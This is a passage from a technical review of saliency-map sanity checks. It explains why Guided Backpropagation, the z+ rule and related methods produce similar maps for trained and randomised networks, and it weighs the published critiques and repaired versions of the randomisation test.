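Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i, j)$ is active, meaning $z_{ij} > 0$, and 0 otherwise. This is also the derivative of the ReLU. Away from the border, each pixel feeds nine units, and it enters $z_{i-k,\,j-m}$ with the weight $w_{km}$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-m}\, w_{km}.$$

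(The original derivation numbers the filter in mirror image, so it has plus signs where this one has minus signs.) The pixel values no longer appear in the gradient, which depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area, these units all receive the same input and are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Along an edge, some units receive input from both sides and may be in a different state from their neighbours, which changes the gradient.

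In one dimension we can follow this by hand. Take the signal $(5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1)$, which has one edge, and an untrained filter that happens to be $(1, -2)$. At each position the filter computes the left value minus twice the right value:

$$z = (-5, -5, 3, -1, -1).$$

Only the third unit is active. Its value is $x_3 - 2x_4$, so the gradient of the network's output is $(0, 0, 1, -2, 0, 0)$. The gradient is nonzero only at the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges.

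The filter $(2, -1)$ gives $z = (5, 5, 9, 1, 1)$, so every unit is active and the gradient is $(2, 1, 1, 1, 1, -1)$. The first and last values differ only because those pixels feed one unit instead of two. The gradient is flat across the edge, so a map would show nothing there. An edge shows up only if it changes which units are active. This filter would respond to a steep edge in the other direction. For the signal $(1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5)$, the third unit switches off and the gradient becomes $(2, 1, -1, 2, 1, -1)$. The filter $(1, -2)$ leaves all units inactive for that signal. A network with many random filters is therefore likely to have some that mark any given strong edge.

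For this one-layer network, the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all looked like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues also compared an edge detector's output with maps from the trained Inception v3 for three photographs. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had changed least under randomisation, looked most like the edge detector's output. The researchers then blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the originals.

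They concluded that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image. The blacked-out photograph supports this for those two methods, but it is only weak evidence about saliency methods in general. People can easily mistake edges for an explanation because edges tend to fall on parts of an object that seem relevant to its class.

The derivation covers one layer and one filter, and the researchers suggested only that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers. It evidently doesn't hold in any simple way for the plain gradient, because the gradient map of a deep untrained network looks like static. Guided Backpropagation, however, gives a clear picture from the same network.

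### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a random network with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whatever class the map is meant to explain. The proof starts from a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that weights every unit separately for each class. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

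Consider a single patch $y$ of the image. Filter $w_i$ is active on it if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and $V_i$ is the weight that connects the resulting unit to the class score. Guided Backpropagation keeps a filter only if it is active and its output weight is positive, so the patch receives the scores

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; N \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

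For large $N$, the sum approaches $N$ times its expected value, and because $V_i$ and $w_i$ are independent, that value is the product of two averages. The average of $\max(V_i, 0)$ is a positive number. The average of the active filters points in the direction of the patch. For the patch $(0, 1)$, for example, the filters $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are active because they point partly in the patch's direction, while $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are not. The two active filters add up to $(0, 2)$, which points exactly in the patch's direction because their sideways parts cancel and their upward parts add.

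The method then adds the overlapping patches back together. If all patches had the same length $\lVert y \rVert$, the result would be a multiple of the original image, ignoring the borders, and normalisation would remove the factor. Real patches differ in length, and the formula divides each patch by its length, so the recovered image has more even contrast than the original.

The plain gradient uses $V_i$ in place of $\max(V_i, 0)$. Because $V_i$ averages to 0, the image cancels out and only noise remains. A faint trace of the image survives in the noise's covariance, but it is too weak to matter in a picture of realistic size. The one-layer network of Adebayo and colleagues gave a structured gradient map because it adds up its units with a weight of 1 each, so nothing cancels. With many random filters, its plain gradient would recover the image too.

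Deconvnet, an older method, blocks negative signals on the way back but doesn't account for which units were active. In this network it therefore averages over all filters and produces noise. Adding max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, makes Deconvnet work much like Guided Backpropagation, because max-pooling mostly selects active units. The match is never perfect, and Nie and colleagues think this may explain the texture-like artefacts in Deconvnet's maps.

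#### How many filters, and how many layers?

Larger patches need more filters for a good recovery. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected layer receives the whole image, so its patch contains about 150,000 values for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation gave a recognisable cat with 256 random convolutional filters but only noise with 4,096 fully connected units. When the photograph was reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 fully connected units could not match a convolutional layer with 64 filters. The clear picture therefore requires both the changed backward rule and the local connections of a convolutional network.

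The researchers argue that in deeper random networks, the signal propagated back to the lowest layer is still approximately independent normal noise with mean 0, so it can replace $V_i$ without changing the rest of the calculation. Results from an untrained VGG-16 supported this. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet reconstructed every fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient gave noise. The results for ResNet-50, a network with shortcuts between its layers, were similar apart from a grid-like texture.

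#### Trained networks

The theorem does not apply to trained networks, because their weights are not independent normal draws. For these networks, Nie and colleagues argue less rigorously that the filters cover only a small part of the space of possible patches. Some patches, such as those without edges, therefore activate no filters and drop out of the map, leaving a partial copy of the image. The copy is nearly the same for every class because, in VGG-16, the weights into different units of the first fully connected layer have almost the same distribution. Nie and colleagues checked this on only two randomly chosen units out of 4,096, which is weak evidence for the whole layer.

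Experiments supported the prediction. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet maps did, in both the trained and the untrained VGG-16. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

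Training does visibly change these maps. When Nie and colleagues loaded the learned weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up, more of the background disappeared with each additional convolutional layer. Learned weights in the fully connected layers made almost no further difference. When they re-initialised only the lowest layer of the trained network, the map became blurry. At first glance, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation maps looked very similar to the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. But the maps left out some background that the edge detector marked. A viewer who knew this might be able to tell a trained VGG-16's map from an untrained one's by the missing background.

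These changes conflict with the 2018 randomisation test, in which Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the lowest layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, obtained different maps for this method and confirmed that a bug in the earlier implementation had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. All three studies agree that these maps ignore the upper layers, so that finding stands, but the claim that they also ignore the layers nearest the image does not. It is unclear whether the bug affected the two near-identical maps of the hand X-ray.

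*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) uses weaker assumptions to reach similar results about image recovery, and extends these results to some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. In that theory, the map depends on how well the backward signals line up with the input as they pass through the layers, and changing the weights alters the map if it destroys this alignment.

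### Why the upper layers stop mattering in layer-wise relevance propagation

Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation also produce nearly the same map when the upper layers are random, but for a different reason. Many practitioners use a variant called the $z^+$-rule, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. With $(t)^+$ for $\max(t, 0)$, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+}\, R_k .$$

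For a given image, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The map is the product of all these matrices applied to the relevance at the output. The rule is central to Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, and a common preset of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Products of such matrices tend to forget what they started with. Suppose for simplicity that every layer has two units and the same matrix,

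$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and compare two opposite starting points, with all the relevance on the first top unit, $(1, 0)$, or all of it on the second, $(0, 1)$.

| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.720, 0.280) | (0.560, 0.440) |
| 4 | (0.675, 0.325) | (0.650, 0.350) |

Both approach $(2/3, 1/3)$, and after ten layers they differ by only about 0.0001. The pattern at the bottom of the network is almost the same whether the top contributes learned weights, random weights or a different class.

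Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be a sequence of matrices without negative entries that converges to a limit. Unless that limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other, the product of the matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^T$ for two vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, a multiple of $c$, so $v$ determines only the length and sign of the result. Normalisation then removes the length. The sign can flip when the last layer is random, so the researchers also compared each map with the inverted original and reported the higher similarity.

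The proof is geometric. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each column of the next product combines the earlier columns with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside the cone. The widest angle between two columns can therefore never grow. Its cosine never falls and cannot exceed 1, so the cosine must converge. Outside the excluded cases, the limit must be 1, because if it were lower, further multiplications would keep raising the cosine by at least a fixed factor and it would not converge. The identity matrix is an excluded case because its columns are at right angles and it leaves every vector unchanged.

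The convergence is fast, although a theorem about infinite products doesn't guarantee much about 16 layers. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices modelled on the layers of VGG-16, the columns of the product became identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Sixt and colleagues then tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network by feeding two random relevance vectors into an upper layer and measuring the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors in lower layers. All the methods with a changed backward rule reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the form of layer-wise relevance propagation that equals gradient times input. One setting with large negative weights converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, the $z^+$-rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles Spaniel".

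DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction and propagated the two separately, DeepLIFT converged too. According to the researchers, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM avoid convergence because they use the true gradient.

The proof of convergence could not be extended to Pattern Attribution, where the evidence is measurements from a single set of pattern matrices. It also doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward calculation is no longer a plain product of matrices. For that method, the paper refers to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Convolutions slow convergence. A 1-by-1 pixel filter never mixes neighbouring positions, so relevance converges only within each position, and the upper layers can still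 determine which positions are bright. This explains why a popular mixed recipe, which uses the $z^+$-rule only in the convolutional layers, partly passes the randomisation test. On VGG-16, its maps changed in the brightness of whole regions, but the details within those regions stayed the same.

Convergence to rank 1 explains why the upper layers lose their influence, but not why the remaining pattern looks like the object. The direction $c$ comes mainly from the lower layers, which keep their learned filters in a partly re-initialised network. A fully untrained network has no learned filters, so the shape has to come from the image. If the $z^+$-rule also runs in the layer nearest the image, it can supply that shape directly, because each pixel's share is proportional to the pixel's own value.

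### Architecture as a prior

The explanations so far concern the attribution method, but the structure of a convolutional network also plays a part, because it determines what kinds of pattern the network can respond to even before training.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, set out to explain a strange result by other researchers. A simple classifier that used the outputs of random, untrained filters had recognised 53 per cent of the images in a standard collection of objects, against 54.2 per cent after the filters were trained. Saxe and colleagues studied a unit that applies one filter at every position of a small area, squares the results and adds them up. For any filter, random or not, the image of a fixed total strength that activates this unit most is a pattern of regular stripes, a sine wave at the filter's strongest frequency.

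The proof rewrites the image and the filter as sums of waves. In this form a convolution becomes a multiplication, and the unit's activation is proportional to

$$\sum_{\omega} |F(\omega)|^2\, |X(\omega)|^2,$$

where $F(\omega)$ and $X(\omega)$ are the strengths of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in the filter and in the image. If the total of $|X(\omega)|^2$ is fixed, the sum is largest when the image consists of only the wave for which $|F(\omega)|$ is largest. Suppose an untrained filter happens to be $(1, -1)$ and runs around a strip of four pixels as if the ends were joined. A flat strip gives 0, a single step $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ gives 2, and the stripes $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ give 4. Shifting the stripes by a pixel still gives 4. The unit thus prefers a certain pattern wherever it occurs, without any training.

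The exact result requires this wrap-around, but Saxe and colleagues show that a sine wave is also nearly optimal for an ordinary convolution if the area is large. The result does not cover filters that respond most to uniform brightness, for which the best input is a flat area.

These properties carry information about images. On greyscale versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, the best architecture reached 53.2 per cent accuracy with random weights and 59.5 per cent after training, while a classifier on the raw pixels reached 28.2 per cent. In each case the final classifier was trained on the correct labels, and the random filters only supplied it with useful descriptions of the images. A wholly untrained network, whose final classifier is also random, still classifies at chance level. The theorem concerns squared responses, whereas modern networks mostly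 use ReLUs and max-pooling, and it describes what activates a unit but does not predict any saliency map.

Further evidence comes from networks that generate images. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) fed a fixed block of noise to a convolutional generator with random weights, then adjusted the weights until the output matched one target image. The network matched a natural photograph much faster than it matched white noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. When the target was noisy, stopping early enough produced a clean image. When they used the method to enlarge small pictures fourfold, it scored 29.90 decibels for fidelity to the original on a standard test set, compared with 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many images.

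The generator was fitted to only one image, so its tendency to produce natural-looking pictures must come from its structure. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) states that a suitable convolutional network tends to produce smooth outputs from random inputs. Adebayo and colleagues cite such results to argue that a map that doesn't depend on the learned weights may still contain information about the architecture. These results support the argument about saliency maps only indirectly, because the generator is not a classifier and its weights do not stay random, since the method fits them to the target over thousands of steps.

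*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) reports that an untrained ResNet-50 could locate objects in photographs, sometimes several at once, with little variation between three random initialisations. If the feature maps of the last convolutional layer respond more strongly to the object even before training, an untrained network's Grad-CAM map might also highlight it. But Grad-CAM weights those feature maps by gradients, which have random signs in an untrained network, so the responses to the object could also cancel out.

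### Do the explanations apply to transformers?

In the same experiments, untrained vision transformers were much worse at locating objects than pretrained ones. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* concludes that untrained convolutional networks can locate objects because of their structure, and that this does not extend to vision transformers. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it dates from 2021 and tests whether networks can locate objects, not whether two saliency maps look alike.

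Multiplication by the input does not depend on the architecture, so a gradient-times-input map of a digit on a black background will show the digit for an untrained transformer as well as for an untrained convolutional network. The edge effect and the image recovery proof both rely on small filters that slide over the image, followed by ReLUs, but transformers usually cut the image into separate patches and often use smoother functions than the ReLU. In a transformer with no ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation is just the gradient, as it was for EfficientDet-D0.

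The rank-1 theorem holds for any suitable chain of non-negative matrices. Softmax makes attention weights positive, so a method that multiplies them across layers could also lose the influence of the upper layers. However, transformers also carry each patch's information past the attention step unchanged, which acts like adding an identity matrix and slows the convergence to rank 1. Sixt and colleagues measured only convolutional networks, so it is an open question whether real transformers are deep enough for this to happen.

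## Does a similar map prove that the method ignores the model?

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their 2018 results that methods that fail their tests are inadequate for debugging a network, explaining what it has learned about the relation between inputs and outputs, or finding outliers in the data. A trained and a randomised network compute different things, so a map that depends on the network should differ between them. For some methods, the two maps are nearly the same. By this reasoning, those methods must ignore the network, and a method that ignores a network can't explain it.

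Critics mostly accept the last step of the argument, since an edge detector cannot explain a classifier. Some argue instead that the maps were less alike than measured. Others argue that the right map is sometimes the same for both networks, or that a partly re-initialised network still computes much of what it did before.

### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute began before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Its short forerunner, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had already reported that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained ones. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They argued only that the evidence against the method was faulty, not that the method is trustworthy.

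Their first target was the absolute rank correlation on MNIST. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of 0 under any network. Shared zeros alone push the correlation up. If a share $q$ of the pixels is 0 in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large map is

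$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

The expected correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. We should therefore expect a correlation near 1 between two MNIST maps, even if the two networks have nothing in common.

Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlations for 50 digits while re-initialising a small convolutional network from the top down. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0.0. Without signs, and counting only non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed this remainder to the multiplication by the pixel values, because two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424. The re-initialised network's scores were therefore about as unrelated to the trained network's as Integrated Gradients scores for the same digit can be.

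Adebayo and colleagues state that their longer paper addresses these concerns. It reports signed correlations beside absolute ones and adds photographs, in which few pixels are exactly black, so zeros shared by both maps can't explain why the junco stayed visible in the maps from Inception v3. But the signed results support Sundararajan and Taly's narrower point that the scores from Integrated Gradients depend on the weights, even where a one-colour picture of those scores hardly changes.

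### Does the image belong in the map?

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $x - x'$, the difference between the image and the baseline. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the top-down test onwards, and SSIM was about half as high. For the MNIST network trained on shuffled labels, the digit also disappeared from the map without the factor. The researchers averaged SSIM over only ten images, but the gap was large and is expected from the formula. They recommend that users compare both versions of a map to see how much of its structure comes from the image.

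The multiplication does belong in a map of contributions, however. In the model $2a - b$, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, so a bright pixel can contribute a lot under almost any weights, while a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing. Contribution maps from two different networks should therefore share some of the image. Without the multiplication, the map shows average sensitivity instead, and its values no longer add up to the change in the output.

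Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on a sentiment classifier built from BERT, a language model. The median cosine similarity was close to zero after re-initialisation, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancelled in the sum, which removed most of the trace of the input. Integrated Gradients can therefore fail the test on photographs but pass it on text, so failure doesn't depend on the method alone.

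### When both networks deserve the same map

When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit, since the picture contains nothing else, so a correct map for it may look similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in such a case reveal nothing about the method. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, because most of its photographs also have one centred object.

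They restate the test as a question about cause and effect: how much does the map $S$ of a given image $x$ change when a trained network replaces an untrained one? The answer depends on the task $t$ that the network learned, so they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, because it affects both the trained network and the choice of images. That label doesn't quite fit their own causal diagram, in which holding the image fixed already removes the confounding. The task matters for a simpler reason, which is that "the trained network" is a different network for each task.

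To test Guided Backpropagation fairly, they designed tasks where the correct map is known and differs from a picture of the whole image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from an untrained network's. In another task, some images contained a rectangle or a circle beside the digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to identify.

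The most realistic task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of five classes, here the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of an untrained ResNet-18 and a pretrained one without the fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. This was true for both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation.

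These results come from example maps judged by eye, but they are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on training. They don't show that the method is suitable for every use. One task with a clear difference is enough to make the average difference across tasks non-zero, but a radiologist uses the method on a single task, where the difference may be tiny. The results also don't show whether the upper layers affect the map, because they compare trained networks with an entirely untrained one, and a network that learns to disregard baboons may do so by changing its lower layers.

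### What top-down randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, question whether the partly re-initialised network is as different as the test assumes. Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, some forms of which do badly in the test. They write the network as

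$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and $g$ for the upper layers with the random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. A faithful map must then give that pixel a score of 0 both before and after the randomisation, which makes the two maps partly alike.

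They illustrated this by re-initialising everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 with five sets of random weights. In the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a fish's outline and a golf ball stood out each time, while a lake and the grass scored low. The lake and grass also scored low in a map of layer 12 itself, which the random layers could not affect.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit's weights are independent normal draws with mean 0, and its inputs form two equally large groups, with every activation in one at least five times as large as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 6 per cent. The unit's output changes with every draw, but the same regions of the image usually dominate it. Binder and colleagues prove this for one unit and offer example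 maps as evidence that it extends to whole networks.

Re-initialising a layer may not change the output much in a network with shortcut connections. Randomising a single convolutional layer in ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, because the shortcut carried the earlier signal around the random layer. A completely different map would therefore misrepresent how little the network had changed.

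These arguments show that a faithful map can change less than one might expect, but not that a map is faithful because it barely changes. They do not apply when no learned weights remain, as when Guided Backpropagation produces a clear photograph from an untrained VGG-16. They also do not undermine the evidence that Sixt and colleagues obtained without random weights, when the $z^+$-rule gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel".

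### Why noise scores well

A map can also change for the wrong reason. Imagine a method that ignores both the network and the image and returns fresh random numbers each time. Its maps for a trained and a randomised network would have nothing in common, so it would pass with an excellent score. Binder and colleagues trace this to the second factor of SSIM, which depends on the covariance between the two maps. If the covariance is 0, the expected SSIM in a window is at most

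$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps. For scores between 0 and 1, with variances of 0.04 and the common setting $C_2 = 0.0009$, this comes to about 0.01. They prove that, among maps with fixed averages and no negative covariance, uncorrelated maps have the lowest possible value.

The gradient of a deep ReLU network fluctuates much like noise from pixel to pixel, which gives gradient maps an advantage over smoother ones. A low SSIM therefore mixes two effects, the change in the network and the noisiness of the method. (The same doubt hangs over the halved SSIM for Integrated Gradients without the input factor, since those maps are noisier too.)

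Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with a faithfulness test that replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, one by one. If the map is right, the class probability should fall quickly. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below all three.

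The blurring test isn't conclusive either. The researchers admit that it creates unnatural images and that altering the images in other ways would give different results. A map of edges may do well because blurring destroys edges, regardless of the network. But the disagreement is good evidence against using SSIM after randomisation to rank methods.

### Repaired versions of the test

To remove noise that may distort the comparison, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, average each network's map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the two. They also randomise the layers from the image upwards, so that no learned lower layers remain beneath random ones. In this version, called Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), the SSIM of gradient methods rose markedly, while that of Guided Backpropagation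 and the $z^+$-rule hardly changed.

The gap between the methods shrank only a little, though. The largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, then noise accounts for only a small part of the gradient methods' lead.

A second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they spread over many. The result of the test is the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully randomised network's map $\hat{e}$:

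$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become more disordered. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods this way on photographs, digits and clothing. No method was best on every task, and none became as disordered as a purely random map.

Discarding the comparison means the test can no longer detect when scores only change position, because a histogram doesn't record where they are. In the earlier eight-pixel example of a bird's outline, the two maps contain the same scores in a different order, so their histograms are identical. The test would show no change, even though two of the four outline pixels changed sign.

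### What a failure can establish

Defenders of the randomisation test can reply that nobody should have used it to rank methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. On this reading, a method that fails the test can be ruled out, but passing isn't enough to show that a method works. Binder and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that changing the model's parameters should change the explanation, and would keep the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether it does.

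This reply answers the complaint about noise well. A random-number generator passes the test, but passing was never meant to prove anything. The reply also eases Yona and Greenfeld's worry that the condition is too weak to separate good methods from one another.

Calling the test a necessary condition does not answer the objections about signs, tasks and surviving lower layers, because those objections are that sound methods can fail the test. A necessary condition can rule out a method only if every sound method meets it. Integrated Gradients would fail on digits if the researcher dropped the signs, and much of a perfectly faithful method's map could stay the same when only the top layers are random. A failure is the strongest evidence against a method when the measure keeps the signs, every layer is random and the image contains something that the trained network has learned to ignore.

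### Altering a method so that it passes

Some researchers responded to the tests by changing the methods. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that gradient times input marks many of the same pixels whichever class it explains. Their method computes a map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets every other pixel to 0.

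Suppose a network chooses "bird" over "plane" and "kite", and gradient times input gives four pixels these scores:

| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 5 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Plane | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Kite | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

"Bird" wins the first pixel because its score there is the highest, and the third because its score there is the lowest. It loses the second pixel to "plane" and the fourth to "kite", so its map is zero at those two pixels. The final map is $(5, 0, -3, 0)$.

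In a randomised network, no class has a systematic advantage at any pixel. Gupta and Arora estimate that each pixel becomes 0 with probability $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ classes. Their rule keeps both the highest positive and the lowest negative scores, so the probability should be nearer $1 - 2/k$. With 1,000 classes, the map is almost empty under either estimate. In a trained network, the chosen class has a much higher total score than the others, often two or four times as high, so it keeps more of its pixels.

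The results matched this reasoning. On VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird went almost blank once the final layer was random, while the ordinary gradient times input map still showed the bird. On MNIST with shuffled labels, a digit 3 disappeared from the competitive map. Competition also removed much of the bird from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16.

Gupta and Arora present example pictures to show that competition improves the maps, but no test of faithfulness in which they alter the image and measure the effect on the score. Competition has some justification, because a classifier's choice depends on how the classes compare, and a pixel that supports "plane" more than "bird" does not help explain why "bird" won. But the second pixel in the table contributes 2 to the bird score, and the final map gives it 0. The remaining scores add up to 2 instead of 5, so the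 map no longer accounts for the output. The blank map also follows from the competition rule itself, which would empty almost any set of 1,000 unrelated random maps. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the trained network's map has improved. Competition does help viewers in practice, because an almost empty picture is much easier to recognise as suspect than a picture of a bird.

### Random networks as a statistical null

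*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more formal use for random networks, which is to count a finding only if it stands out from what the same method finds in them. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparently significant brain activity because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks can produce similar false discoveries.

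The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits its network. For a saliency map, the paper suggests the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the input. The researcher then repeats the analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_{\text{null}} \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1},$$

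where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's result. If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05, provided none of them matches the trained network.

The paper's own experiments use probes on language models. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer stood out when the probes were compared with probes on 100 re-initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out. Much of the information was already in the representation of the words and survived passing through random layers, just as the outline of a bird survives in a saliency map.

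For saliency maps, this procedure has the advantage that the trained and randomised maps don't have to look different, because it tests whether each map fits its own network. But the result depends heavily on the choice of $T$. For both the small model $2a - b$ and a random version of it, $-0.4a + 0.7b$, gradient times input gives the exact effect of setting either pixel to 0, so the correlation is perfect in both. Every random copy ties with the trained model and $\hat{p}$ is 1, even though the explanation is exactly right. With this statistic, a significant result would show that the method fits the trained network unusually well, while a non-significant one could mean that it fits all the networks badly or all of them perfectly.

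What the comparison tests also depends on how the network is randomised. Re-initialising the whole network shows what the architecture and input produce on their own, while randomising a single block tests whether that block matters. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of what people understand, so a significant result wouldn't mean that a viewer can see how the trained network's map differs from a random network's.

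### Information that the eye may miss

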